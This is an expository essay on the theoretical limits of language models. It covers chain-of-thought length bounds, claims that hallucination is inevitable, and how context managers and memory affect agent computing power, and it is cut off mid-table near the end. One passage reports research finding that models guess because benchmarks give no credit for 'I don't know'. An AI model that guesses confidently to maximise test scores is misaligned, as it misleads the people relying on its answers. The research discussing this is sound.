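A model can track parity with a chain of one token per bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that no such chain can be much shorter under unique hard attention, where each head attends only to the token with the highest score.

To show that a chain computing parity has to grow in proportion to the input, the proof first fixes some of the input bits so that each vector in the network depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c is a constant. In a network with H heads and L layers, fixing at most another c × H × L bits for each token of the chain then determines the whole chain, and with it the answer. If the chain is short compared with the input, some bits are still free, and changing them cannot affect the answer. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so a chain that short cannot compute it.

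The same method gives bounds for other problems, up to constant factors:

| Problem | Minimum chain length | Best chain in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Multiplying two N-bit numbers | N (for the middle bit) | N log N (for the whole product) |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Reachability in a directed graph with E links and V points | E log V | E log V |

The chain for multiplication uses the Fourier transform. The method taught in school takes about N² steps.

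The constant factors matter for large models. With 64 heads and 100 layers, H × L is 6,400, so even if c were 1, the argument would rule out only chains of fewer than about 40 tokens for a string of 256,000 bits.

A more serious restriction is that unique hard attention excludes averaging, which transformers use to count. Chiang and Cholak found parameters that let a transformer compute parity without a chain, but that transformer uses averaging, so their result doesn't contradict the theorem. The bounds also apply only to the worst case. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn.

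Their experiments suggest that such chains are at least hard to find. They trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, leaving some of the running parities out of the chain. The networks succeeded when the chain kept at least about every third one. When multiplying binary numbers of up to 16 digits, small transformers failed to generalise without a chain but succeeded at every length with the N log N chain. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also wrote chains for parity and multiplication whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

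### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens to write one long chain of reasoning, or many short chains whose answers are put to a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on some graph problems that ask which of two points is connected to a starting point. One chain of polynomial length can search the graph and find the answer. A vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is a TC0 computation, because voting adds only a majority gate. If TC0 does not contain all of logarithmic space, as most theorists believe, the vote does hardly better than guessing.

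The result for longer chains assumes that each step can only look up the neighbours of one point. Suppose the graph consists of two separate paths of 100 links with shuffled labels, and the model has to decide which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the start. With 99 lookups it can always succeed. With 49 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, and taking a vote over even a million attempts of that length doesn't improve its accuracy.

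In a harder example, the model passes a series of junctions, each offering a short route and one twice as long. A model that guesses at each of 20 junctions has about a one in a million chance of taking the short route every time. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that when there are many junctions, chains almost one and a half times as long as the shortest path still do little better than guessing. Chains slightly more than twice as long as the shortest path almost always succeed.

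The one-lookup rule is a simplification, since a forward pass with many layers may follow several links. But tests on a small trained transformer and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the same pattern. Over part of the range, making up for a slightly shorter chain of thought took many more attempts. The problems were chosen to bring out this effect. Many short attempts can work well if each has a fair chance of success and the answer is easy to check.

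### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of dynamic systems requires more serial steps, and that adding parallel computation is not enough. They call a problem inherently serial if it cannot be solved by circuits with majority gates that have polynomial size and depth at most a power of log n. Tracking the cups is not inherently serial in this sense, because log n rounds are enough.

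One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting a distant row would also be a shortcut for every other polynomial-time computation. They also construct decision problems in which even choosing a nearly optimal action is inherently serial. An agent that pursues an end may therefore be unable to speed up its planning by adding processors.

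Aggarwal and Welleck found that longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting at the same token budget on four mathematics benchmarks. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096.

The theoretical argument assumes that some polynomial-time problems are inherently serial, which nobody has proved. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or approximate the answer well enough. They add that for problems harder than polynomial time, the main obstacle is the amount of computation.

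The argument about school mathematics seems weaker to me. Liu and colleagues say that GSM8K questions resemble the evaluation of arithmetic circuits, which is as hard as any polynomial-time problem. As with Kurtulush's labels, that classification does not apply to questions of at most eight steps. The comparison with majority voting is also limited, because voting is a crude way to use parallel computation, and several runs that divided up the work might do better.

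If the hypothesis is right, it limits what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps. The model can add serial steps by writing more tokens, but hard problems would then take a long time, however much hardware is available.

### Direct answers compared with chains

Kurtulush measured how much chains help on standard benchmarks. The three models that had answered directly also answered the same questions with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. He included a fifth benchmark, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a chain and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from answering directly.

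| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 (+59.9) | 63.3 (+58.6) | 71.3 (+2.5) | 85.5 (+3.3) | 61.0 (+9.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.1 (+68.0) | 84.3 (+67.5) | 78.7 (+4.6) | 90.5 (0.0) | 45.7 (−28.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.8 (+53.9) | 87.3 (+55.4) | 84.4 (+2.4) | 95.2 (+0.8) | 85.4 (+23.2) |

Kurtulush had registered his hypotheses in advance, though he had already seen some results for one model. He expected chains to help on tasks that need many successive steps, and they did. He also expected them to be useless or harmful on tasks that need few, because the extra tokens would add noise, but no model did worse with a chain on MMLU or ARC-Challenge.

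The gains were largest on the longest problems. On MATH, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without a chain of thought fell from 45.5% on questions with one step, roughly estimated by counting equations, to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. Memorised answers don't explain the gap. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K questions with different names and numbers, chains of thought still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points.

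The HumanEval results are harder to interpret. Direct answers could run to 256 tokens, so the models had some room for intermediate steps in both conditions. Kurtulush does not explain the 7B model's large drop. That model's direct score of 74.4% was higher than the 32B model's 62.2%, so I suspect that something other than reasoning ability, such as answer format, affected these scores.

A chain also gives a model more total computation, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. A third condition with filler tokens would have helped separate the two.

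### From existence to training

Parity is in TC0, yet a chain makes it far easier to learn, so large gains from a chain do not show that a task lies outside TC0. Amiri and colleagues explain the parity result using Hahn and Rofin's account of sensitivity. A direct answer depends on every bit, while each step of the chain depends only on the previous parity and one new bit. Training can find parameters for such a step much more easily. Chains may help with school mathematics for the same reason.

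Most theorems about chains show only that suitable parameters exist. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that training can find them in a simple case. They proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can train a one-layer softmax transformer to track a state through a series of changes, using examples that include the correct intermediate states. This holds even when the changes are rearrangements of five objects, a problem most theorists believe lies outside TC0.

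How long a problem the learned method can handle depends on the kind of change the model tracks. If the changes are rotations of a ring, exactly one rotation takes a given place to another, and the model learns to attend sharply to the relevant entry in the list. After training on short lists, it can then handle much longer ones. If the changes are arbitrary rearrangements of five objects and the model tracks one of them, many rearrangements make the same move. For example, 24 of the 120 take the object from the second place to the fourth. Irrelevant entries then draw away some of the attention, and the model can handle lists only a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

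Further training can overcome this limit. Huang and colleagues had the model solve problems somewhat longer than its training examples, then trained it on the steps it wrote. They proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum their setting allows, and their experiments with small transformers showed the same growth. The proof covers only this artificial task and a one-layer network that has been shown correct intermediate steps, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a large language model that has to find useful steps itself.

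## Arguments that hard tasks are provably beyond language models

A machine that performs only a billion steps cannot complete a task that needs a trillion. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models and concludes that neither a model nor an agent built on one can carry out tasks above a certain complexity, or check whether others have done so correctly. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Landymore presented it to a wider public in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

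### The argument from counting operations

The argument runs as follows:

1. A model whose vectors hold d numbers performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, whatever the prompt asks for.
2. Some tasks that fit into such a prompt need more operations than that.
3. Nothing can complete a task correctly in fewer steps than the task needs.
4. So a model will hallucinate on these tasks, which means that it will produce a false answer. (Sikka and Sikka also count answers that are right by accident.)
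5. An agent works through a model, so it has the same limit. A second agent cannot check the first one's work either, because checking generally takes as many steps as solving.

Their examples include listing every string of k tokens from a set of n, which takes nᵏ steps, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³. To show that hard tasks exist in general, they cite the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. If one time limit outgrows another by even slightly more than a logarithmic factor, some yes-or-no problem can be solved within the longer limit but not the shorter. Le and colleagues' hierarchy of chain lengths rests on the same theorem.

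The proof constructs such a problem. The task is to take the text of a program, run the program on that text up to the shorter time limit, and return the opposite of its answer. This takes only a little longer than the limit. But no program that always finishes within the limit can do the task, because when given its own text, it would have to return the opposite of its own answer.

The theorem doesn't establish whether any familiar task is hard. The n³ in the matrix example is only the number of multiplications used by the method taught in school, and in 1969 Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81.

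### How many operations a model performs

Sikka and Sikka measured a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. This does not fit their formula, N²·d. The model's vectors hold 3,072 numbers, so the formula gives 887,808 operations, or about 25 million across all 28 layers. The measured figure is more than 4,000 times the 25 million estimate.

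The operation count fits a different formula from N²·d. The model has about 3.21 billion parameters, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 17 tokens require 2 × 3.21 billion × 17, or about 109 billion, operations. N²·d describes how the computation for comparing tokens with one another grows, and in this model that computation overtakes the rest only at about 37,000 tokens.

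A larger number would repair this part of the argument, but the budget would still cover only a single pass over the prompt, which is a more serious problem. Hillel Wayne, a writer on software, made this objection in a comment under a link to the paper *Hallucination Stations*. He pointed out that a processor does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, and nobody concludes that it can't sort a list. A language model likewise performs another pass for every token it writes. If Llama-3.2-3B writes 1,000 tokens, it performs at least another 6.4 trillion operations that premise 1 omits.

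Wayne adds that with enough predictions a model can solve any problem that a computer can solve. That claim is too strong for a model with a fixed context window, which would need storage outside the window for a long computation.

The model also does more computation in these examples when the answer is longer, because it runs a pass for each token. Listing all 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones takes about 10,000 tokens, and so about 10,000 passes. Listing all strings of length 30 would take 32 billion tokens, which is out of reach only because the answer is so long. Sikka and Sikka claim that a model also cannot work out how many such strings there are, but this doesn't require listing them, since the answer is 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824.

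The matrix example fails even by their own formula. Two n-by-n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 2n² tokens, and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. This is more than n³ for every n. Two matrices with 100 rows and columns fill at least 20,000 tokens. For vectors of 3,072 numbers the formula then allows 1.2 trillion operations, while the school method needs one million multiplications. (This doesn't show that a model can multiply them in one pass, since having enough operations is no guarantee that they are the right ones.)

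### Reasoning models and agents

Sikka and Sikka also consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They doubt that the chain helps, though they call this an intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis. One reason they give is that each step has the same limited amount of computation and may need more. This can happen if a model attempts too much in one step, but a model can also split the work into smaller steps, as the constructions for simulating a Turing machine do.

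Their other reason, that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks, is correct. They mention an experiment by Apple researchers with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disc. If the model has to write out every move, any fixed budget will be too small once there are enough discs.

The step from models to agents has less support. An agent may run its model thousands of times and hand a calculation to an ordinary program, so the amount of computation in one pass does not limit what the agent can do. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can achieve more than one model alone, but running the same model several times on different parts of a task adds computation in the same way.

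### Solving and checking

Suppose a driver has to visit the towns A, B, C and D and return to the start. The distances in kilometres are 4 for AB, 3 for BC, 5 for CD, 6 for DA, 7 for AC and 8 for BD. Somebody claims that a round trip of less than 20 km exists and offers A–B–C–D–A as evidence. To check the claim, the driver makes sure that the route visits every town once and adds 4 + 3 + 5 + 6, which makes 18. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, but checking one only requires adding 20 distances and making sure that no town is missed or repeated.

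NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip shorter than 20 km?" is one such problem. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP, where P stands for polynomial time). If they are right, NP-complete problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Wayne objects that Sikka and Sikka overlook this possibility when they argue that agents cannot check one another.

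Their own example is the different question of whether a given route is the *shortest*. With four towns, the driver can compare it with the other two round trips, both 24 km. For larger numbers of towns, nobody knows a kind of evidence that is always short and rules out every shorter route. This check may therefore be hard, although nobody has proved that either, and it would be easy if P = NP.

Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker compares every possible route, which for 20 cities means about 10¹⁷ routes. Held and Karp's 1962 method finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps by reusing the best way through each subset of the cities. A laptop can do that in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so the method only raises the number of cities at which the problem becomes unmanageable.

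The general claim that checking a cubic-time task takes cubic time is also false for matrix multiplication. To check whether A times B equals C, one can choose a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent trials less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while the school method takes a billion.

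Their case is stronger for software. A program with 100 yes-or-no variables can have about 10³⁰ states, and confirming that none of them leads to an error may be infeasible. Running a few thousand tests is easy but leaves almost all the states unexamined. Human programmers release software despite the same difficulty.

### Tasks that stay out of reach

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, list problems on which they expect language models to fail, and mark which entries depend on P ≠ NP. The entry for Presburger arithmetic, the task of deciding which statements about whole numbers, addition and order are provable, doesn't depend on it. Fischer and Rabin showed in 1974 that for statements of length n, any method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c. This limit applies to every computer, so no language model can decide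 all long statements of this kind, with or without tools.

A fixed token budget also excludes some tasks. If Llama-3.2-3B reads and writes 100,000 tokens in total, it performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, so it cannot complete a task that requires 10¹⁶ in that run. The practical limit is far lower if the model records only one elementary step per token. This resource limit rises if the run is longer or the model can start a program.

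### A ground truth built to contradict the model

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about hallucination that does not depend on running time. They define a ground truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every possible input. A model can learn from any number of examples of f. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, there is some input on which its output differs from f's.

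Their proof uses the diagonal argument, the same device as in the time hierarchy theorem. List all the models in some collection that a program can enumerate, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and list all possible questions. Then choose the true answers so that they contradict the entries on the diagonal:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
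| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. Because the output is free text, Xu and colleagues can choose an answer to each question that differs from those of all models up to that point in the list. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later one, so each model fails on infinitely many inputs. The list can contain a single model, so for any model there is a computable f that it fails to compute.

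The proof assumes that the model always finishes, that it learns about f only from examples, and that f may be any computable function. The last assumption matters most. In the table, the true answer to question 1 is "no" only because Model 1 answers "yes". The theorem shows that no learner, including a person who follows a computable procedure, can master every conceivable ground truth. It does not show that a given model will be wrong about chemistry or train times, because nobody chose the true answers in those subjects to contradict the model.

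Xu and colleagues nevertheless apply their result to actual models, because their formal world is part of the real one. They say in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that for any such model, "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The theorem supports that claim only if the real world contains the particular function the model fails on and somebody asks about it.

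Xu and colleagues accept that a model which always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, although their definition strictly counts that reply as a hallucination because it differs from the correct output. They add that a model which answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in *some* formal world. That is true, because two functions can agree on every example so far and differ on the next. But that world need not be the one the model is in, and in any given world, a model that answers only when it is right and otherwise abstains makes no false statements.

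They also say that the theorem about single models no longer applies if a model can consult a database or other outside knowledge, because it then has another way to learn about f. A database of facts helps because its contents depend on what is true, but a model with a calculator is still one computable function, so the diagonal argument still applies to it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, also proves that hallucination is inevitable and describes two "escape routes", one of which uses retrieval.

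Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, also object that a model may fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail. For example, if one question in a million is longer than 10,000 words, a model that fails only on those longer questions has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given question, even though there are infinitely many possible longer questions. They prove that some training method can bring the probability of a false answer as close to zero as desired, for any ground truth, provided that the training data are correct, numerous enough and drawn from the same distribution as the later questions.

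The proof uses a program that memorises its training examples, so it requires an absurd amount of data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. The proof still shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people meet in practice, but it guarantees nothing about a model trained on realistic data or about questions that an adversary picks.

### Why training on true statements can produce false ones

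In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) keep the ground truth fixed and ask how often a model will get it wrong. Their theorem concerns base models, which have gone through only the first phase of training, learning to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. They assume this text contains no errors.

They relate writing true statements to recognising them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, then

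(rate of false output) ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is small if statements above the threshold make up about the same share of the model's output as of the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could reduce its training error just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one correct date and 364 plausible wrong ones, and nothing else about the person reveals which is correct. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance, so it gets about half the cases wrong and the bound on false output is close to 100%.

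To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that dates back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds someone records belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

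These figures apply to facts without any pattern, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would have a large δ, because "I don't know" would be far more common in its output than in its training text. So a model can avoid the errors this theorem predicts by abstaining, but it then no longer reproduces the distribution of its training text. Later phases of training often make models less calibrated anyway.

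Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

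This argument is more informative about actual errors than the diagonal argument, because it gives an error rate and identifies the kind of fact affected. But because it covers only that kind of fact, it places no limit on tasks where the answer follows from a pattern or where the system can look the answer up.

### The broadest claim

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), combines both kinds of argument to claim that hallucination is inevitable for every architecture at every scale. Their diagonal theorem is essentially the one that Xu and colleagues proved, so it has the same restricted meaning. Their proof that each model fails infinitely often also contains a slip. The proof is meant to return to every model repeatedly by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, but that remainder is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. Xu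 and colleagues' construction does establish the result.

Another argument is that a model of finite size can't reproduce functions of unlimited complexity. This is true of any finite store of information. Most of these functions are enormous tables of random entries, which nobody needs a model to reproduce.

They also state that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts with error rate ε and confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, takes a number of examples at least proportional to (m/ε²) log(m/δ). A dependence on 1/ε² is typical of learning from noisy examples. If the examples are correct and all facts are equally common, about m ln(m/δ) examples are enough to show the learner every fact at least once, after which it need not make any errors. For a million facts and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 18 million examples. With a 1% error rate, Mohsin and colleagues' formula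 gives 10,000 times as many, apart from an unknown constant.

The most interesting theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no single method decides this for all programs. If a model answered every case and were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a finite table of corrections would produce such a method. So any model that answers every case must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

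The theorem allows only two answers, "halts" and "runs forever". An agent that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid making false statements. It can report that a program halts if it sees the program halt within an hour, report that it runs forever if it finds a proof, and abstain otherwise. It will still have to abstain on infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the problem matters in practice because users ask questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", but a user asks about a particular loop, and many of those are easy. For example, a loop that subtracts one from a positive whole number until it reaches zero will terminate, and a model can recognise this without being able to decide the question for every program.

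## Limited context and what memory outside the model adds

A model's next token depends only on the text in its context window. If a user gives an instruction early in a long session and the text later outgrows the window, the instruction stops affecting the model unless a program restores it or adds something derived from it. Writing a chain of thought doesn't help, because the chain takes up room in the same window. How well an agent handles a long task therefore depends on the program that manages its context as well as on its model.

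### A fixed model and its context manager

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed model as a system of three fixed parts: a transformer T, a decoding rule D and a context manager C. The context manager keeps a string of tokens, r, which may be much longer than the window. Each step of the system then runs as follows:

1. C builds a text w of at most N tokens from r, where N is the size of the window.
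2. T computes the probabilities for the next token after w, and D picks one token.
3. C uses that token to update r.

T and D stay the same however long the input is, and only r can grow. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly separates the part that makes decisions from its memory, and uses the separation to rank agent systems by computing power.

Cui and colleagues consider only very simple context managers, because one that could run any program would leave nothing for the model to do. These managers may store strings in queues, keep a constant number of extra cells, take tokens from the front of a queue, add tokens to the end, and call the model.

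### Replacing the past with a summary

Suppose the context manager feeds text to the model until the window is full and then prompts it for a summary. The summary replaces everything in the window, and the system continues with the rest of the input.

Cui and colleagues show that such a system is no more powerful than a finite-state machine by simulating it with a Turing machine. The Turing machine reads the input once, from left to right. It copies the window into N cells of a second tape and computes each forward pass in scratch space next to them. When the N cells are full, it clears them and writes the summary at the start. The space this takes depends on the model and its window but not on the length of the input. A Turing machine with constant space can recognise only regular languages, which are the languages a finite-state machine can recognise.

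A system that can carry only a fixed number of bits forward cannot check, for all lengths, whether two strings are equal when the second arrives after the first. Suppose the first string has 11 bits and the system can carry at most ten bits forward. There are 2,048 strings of 11 bits, but only 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer, so at least two different first strings, x and y, must leave the system carrying the same bits. If the second string is x, the system has the same information whether the first was x or y, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

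For a real window with 200,000 token types and room for a million tokens, the number of distinct windows has about 5.3 million digits. If the system could use all of them, this argument would apply only to strings longer than about 17.6 million bits, or 2.2 megabytes. But an agent rarely fills its window with a summary, and a summary of 5,000 tokens can hold at most about 88,000 bits. An agent that keeps only this summary must therefore confuse some pairs of files of just over 11 kilobytes, which is an ordinary file size.

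Many tasks need much less than that. An agent that follows the five cups through a billion swaps can discard each swap after applying it, because its summary only has to contain the cups' current order.

Even string comparison needs only a short summary if the agent knows in advance that the comparison is coming and accepts a tiny risk of error. It can pick a random 64-bit prime, divide the first string by it as a binary number, and keep only the prime and the remainder, which together take up 128 bits. For strings of a billion bits, two different strings leave the same remainder with probability below one in ten billion. The theorem still holds, because longer strings eventually need a longer prime. An agent that doesn't know what it will have to do with the string can't choose such a summary.

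### Keeping the rest in a queue or a file

Another simple context manager keeps the whole text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the N tokens at the front and generates a new one, which the manager adds to the back as it removes the first token. The queue's length stays the same, so an input of n tokens gives the system n tokens of memory. Cui and colleagues show that this system can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute in linear space (proportional to n).

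A transformer needs a window of only two tokens to imitate any linear-space Turing machine. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini showed in 2024 that a queue system can do this if each new token can be any function of the first two tokens in the queue. Cui and colleagues later proved that a one-layer transformer can compute every such function.

The queue system can compare strings of any length, but very slowly. Each time the text goes through the queue, the model writes an updated copy of it. With a window of two tokens, information moves by at most one place per copy. Two strings of 1,000 tokens start about 1,000 places apart, so comparing them takes at least 1,000 copies of about 2,000 tokens each, or two million forward passes.

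Chat programs often use a different kind of sliding window, which keeps the most recent N tokens and deletes everything older. That system never stores more than N tokens, so it is as limited as one that relies on summaries. The queue is more powerful because it keeps the tokens outside the window, and they return to the window later.

If the model can write two tokens for each one that leaves the queue, the queue can grow, and the system can then simulate any Turing machine. A file that the model can read and write has the same effect, because the file serves as the tape and the model only has to apply the machine's rules.

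| What the context manager keeps | Memory for an input of n tokens | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| A summary in the window | Constant | At most what a finite-state machine can |
| A queue of fixed length | Proportional to n | Exactly what a linear-space Turing machine can |
| A growing queue, or a file it can read and write | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

The last row describes what suitable parameters could achieve. Schuurmans's 2023 paper gave experimental evidence that an existing model can carry out each required step, but no proof of how a transformer does so. A real file is also finite, but a one-terabyte disk holds about 450,000 times as many bits as a million-token window.

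### The dispute over the word "Turing-complete"

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved a theorem about the window itself. They consider transformers whose parameters and precision stay fixed while the window grows to a length s(n), which is at least the input length n. The yes-or-no problems that such transformers can solve with a chain of thought are exactly those that a Turing machine can solve in space proportional to s(n):

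WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

In one direction of the proof, a Turing machine simulates the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens and computing the next one from them, which takes at most a constant multiple of s(n) cells. In the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue that contains the tape. At each step the transformer looks up the oldest token in the window and the current state, then writes a new token, and the oldest token drops out.

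Earlier constructions needed a context window as long as the whole computation. If a Turing machine takes a million steps but uses only 1,000 cells, Li and Wang's construction needs a window of roughly 1,000 tokens instead of a million, but the model may have to write about a billion tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) reduces both the window and the chain of thought by a factor of L by packing L steps of the computation into each token.

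The transformer finds the oldest token using a position code that marks the token s(n) − 1 places back. Somebody has to move this mark for a longer input. Cui and colleagues therefore say the result is about a family of models, each with its own window, and object that it doesn't show that any single model is Turing-complete.

Li and Wang's theorem and this objection are compatible. The theorem shows how long a window a task requires, and that a longer input doesn't require more parameters or higher precision. As the objection establishes, it doesn't show what a given deployed model can do once a task needs a longer window than the model has.

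Cui and colleagues compare such a family of models to a set of circuits, which is somewhat unfair to Li and Wang. Li and Wang's models differ only in a position code that follows an explicit formula, so moving from one model to another is more like adding memory to a laptop. But Li and Wang chose the parameters by hand, so it remains an empirical question whether a trained model keeps its abilities when its developers extend the context window.

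Li and Wang also suggest that one small transformer could in principle achieve a form of general reasoning by running Levin's universal search, which tries all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. The search is slower than the best program by a factor that doubles with every bit of that program's length. For a 1,000-bit program the factor is about 10³⁰¹, so a Turing-complete system can still be useless for a given task.

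### One changed token in a long input

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask what a single transformer could do with an unlimited context window. They first assume fixed precision, which means that the position codes eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero. But a model that evaluates every sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 must tell them all apart, because each number of terms gives a different value. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought.

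For unlimited precision they use a different argument. They change one token in an input of n tokens, other than the last, and ask how far this can move the model's output scores. For a transformer with L layers, they prove that

change in output ≤ C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the model.

The bound holds because attention weights sum to one. A fixed transformer's attention scores have a maximum size, so no token can receive more than a constant multiple of 1/n of the attention at position n. After one layer, the changed token's effect on position n is therefore at most proportional to 1/n. The next layer also averages over the effects at other positions. These add up to at most a constant multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n, so each further layer adds a factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers that reach this bound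 up to a constant, so it can't be improved much.

Changing one digit in a sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. But if the sum is long enough, the change hardly affects the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so the right token can outscore the others only by a tiny margin. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer can do arithmetic of every length with a fixed margin of confidence.

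At practical lengths, the bound permits any change that a real model could produce. For 32 layers and a million tokens, (ln n)³¹/n is about 10²⁹, and the bound falls below C only for inputs longer than about 10⁶⁸ tokens. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also doesn't apply to real models, because they all have finite precision. With rounding, two different scores differ by at least some minimum amount, which further layers can amplify. The same restriction applies to another of their theorems, under which a trained transformer has zero probability of learning arithmetic for all lengths if it may use only a limited number of different chains of thought.

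Attention spread over a long text may still dilute the effect of one important token, but the theorem doesn't show that this happens in a window of a million tokens.

### Working on a small piece at a time

Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent with a memory can simulate any Turing machine, even at finite precision. The memory holds the tape, with the machine's current state written next to the symbol under its head. In each cycle, one transformer checks whether the machine has stopped. A search tool copies the state and the neighbouring symbols out of the memory, a second transformer computes their replacements, and another tool writes these back.

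The second transformer processes only a few tokens at a time, so it works with a tape of any length. Its size depends on the machine's number of states and symbols. The tools only find and replace text, and they are the same for every machine. One transformer can also do both jobs if a special token indicates which one to do.

As written, the proof doesn't quite meet Cui and colleagues' standard of a fixed window, because the first transformer reads the entire memory in each cycle. This is easy to fix, since the second transformer outputs the machine's new state and a tool could use that to detect that the machine has stopped.

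To test the idea, Qiao and colleagues used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. A single model received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning in one response. The agent used the same model in a loop. For 15/5 + 19/3, it first chose the division 15/5, computed 3, and stored 3 + 19/3. It then kept 19/3 as a fraction and added it to 3 to get 28/3. This took three calls to choose an operator and three to do the arithmetic.

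On expressions with 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. For GLM-4.5-Air, Qiao and colleagues also sorted all the errors by type:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
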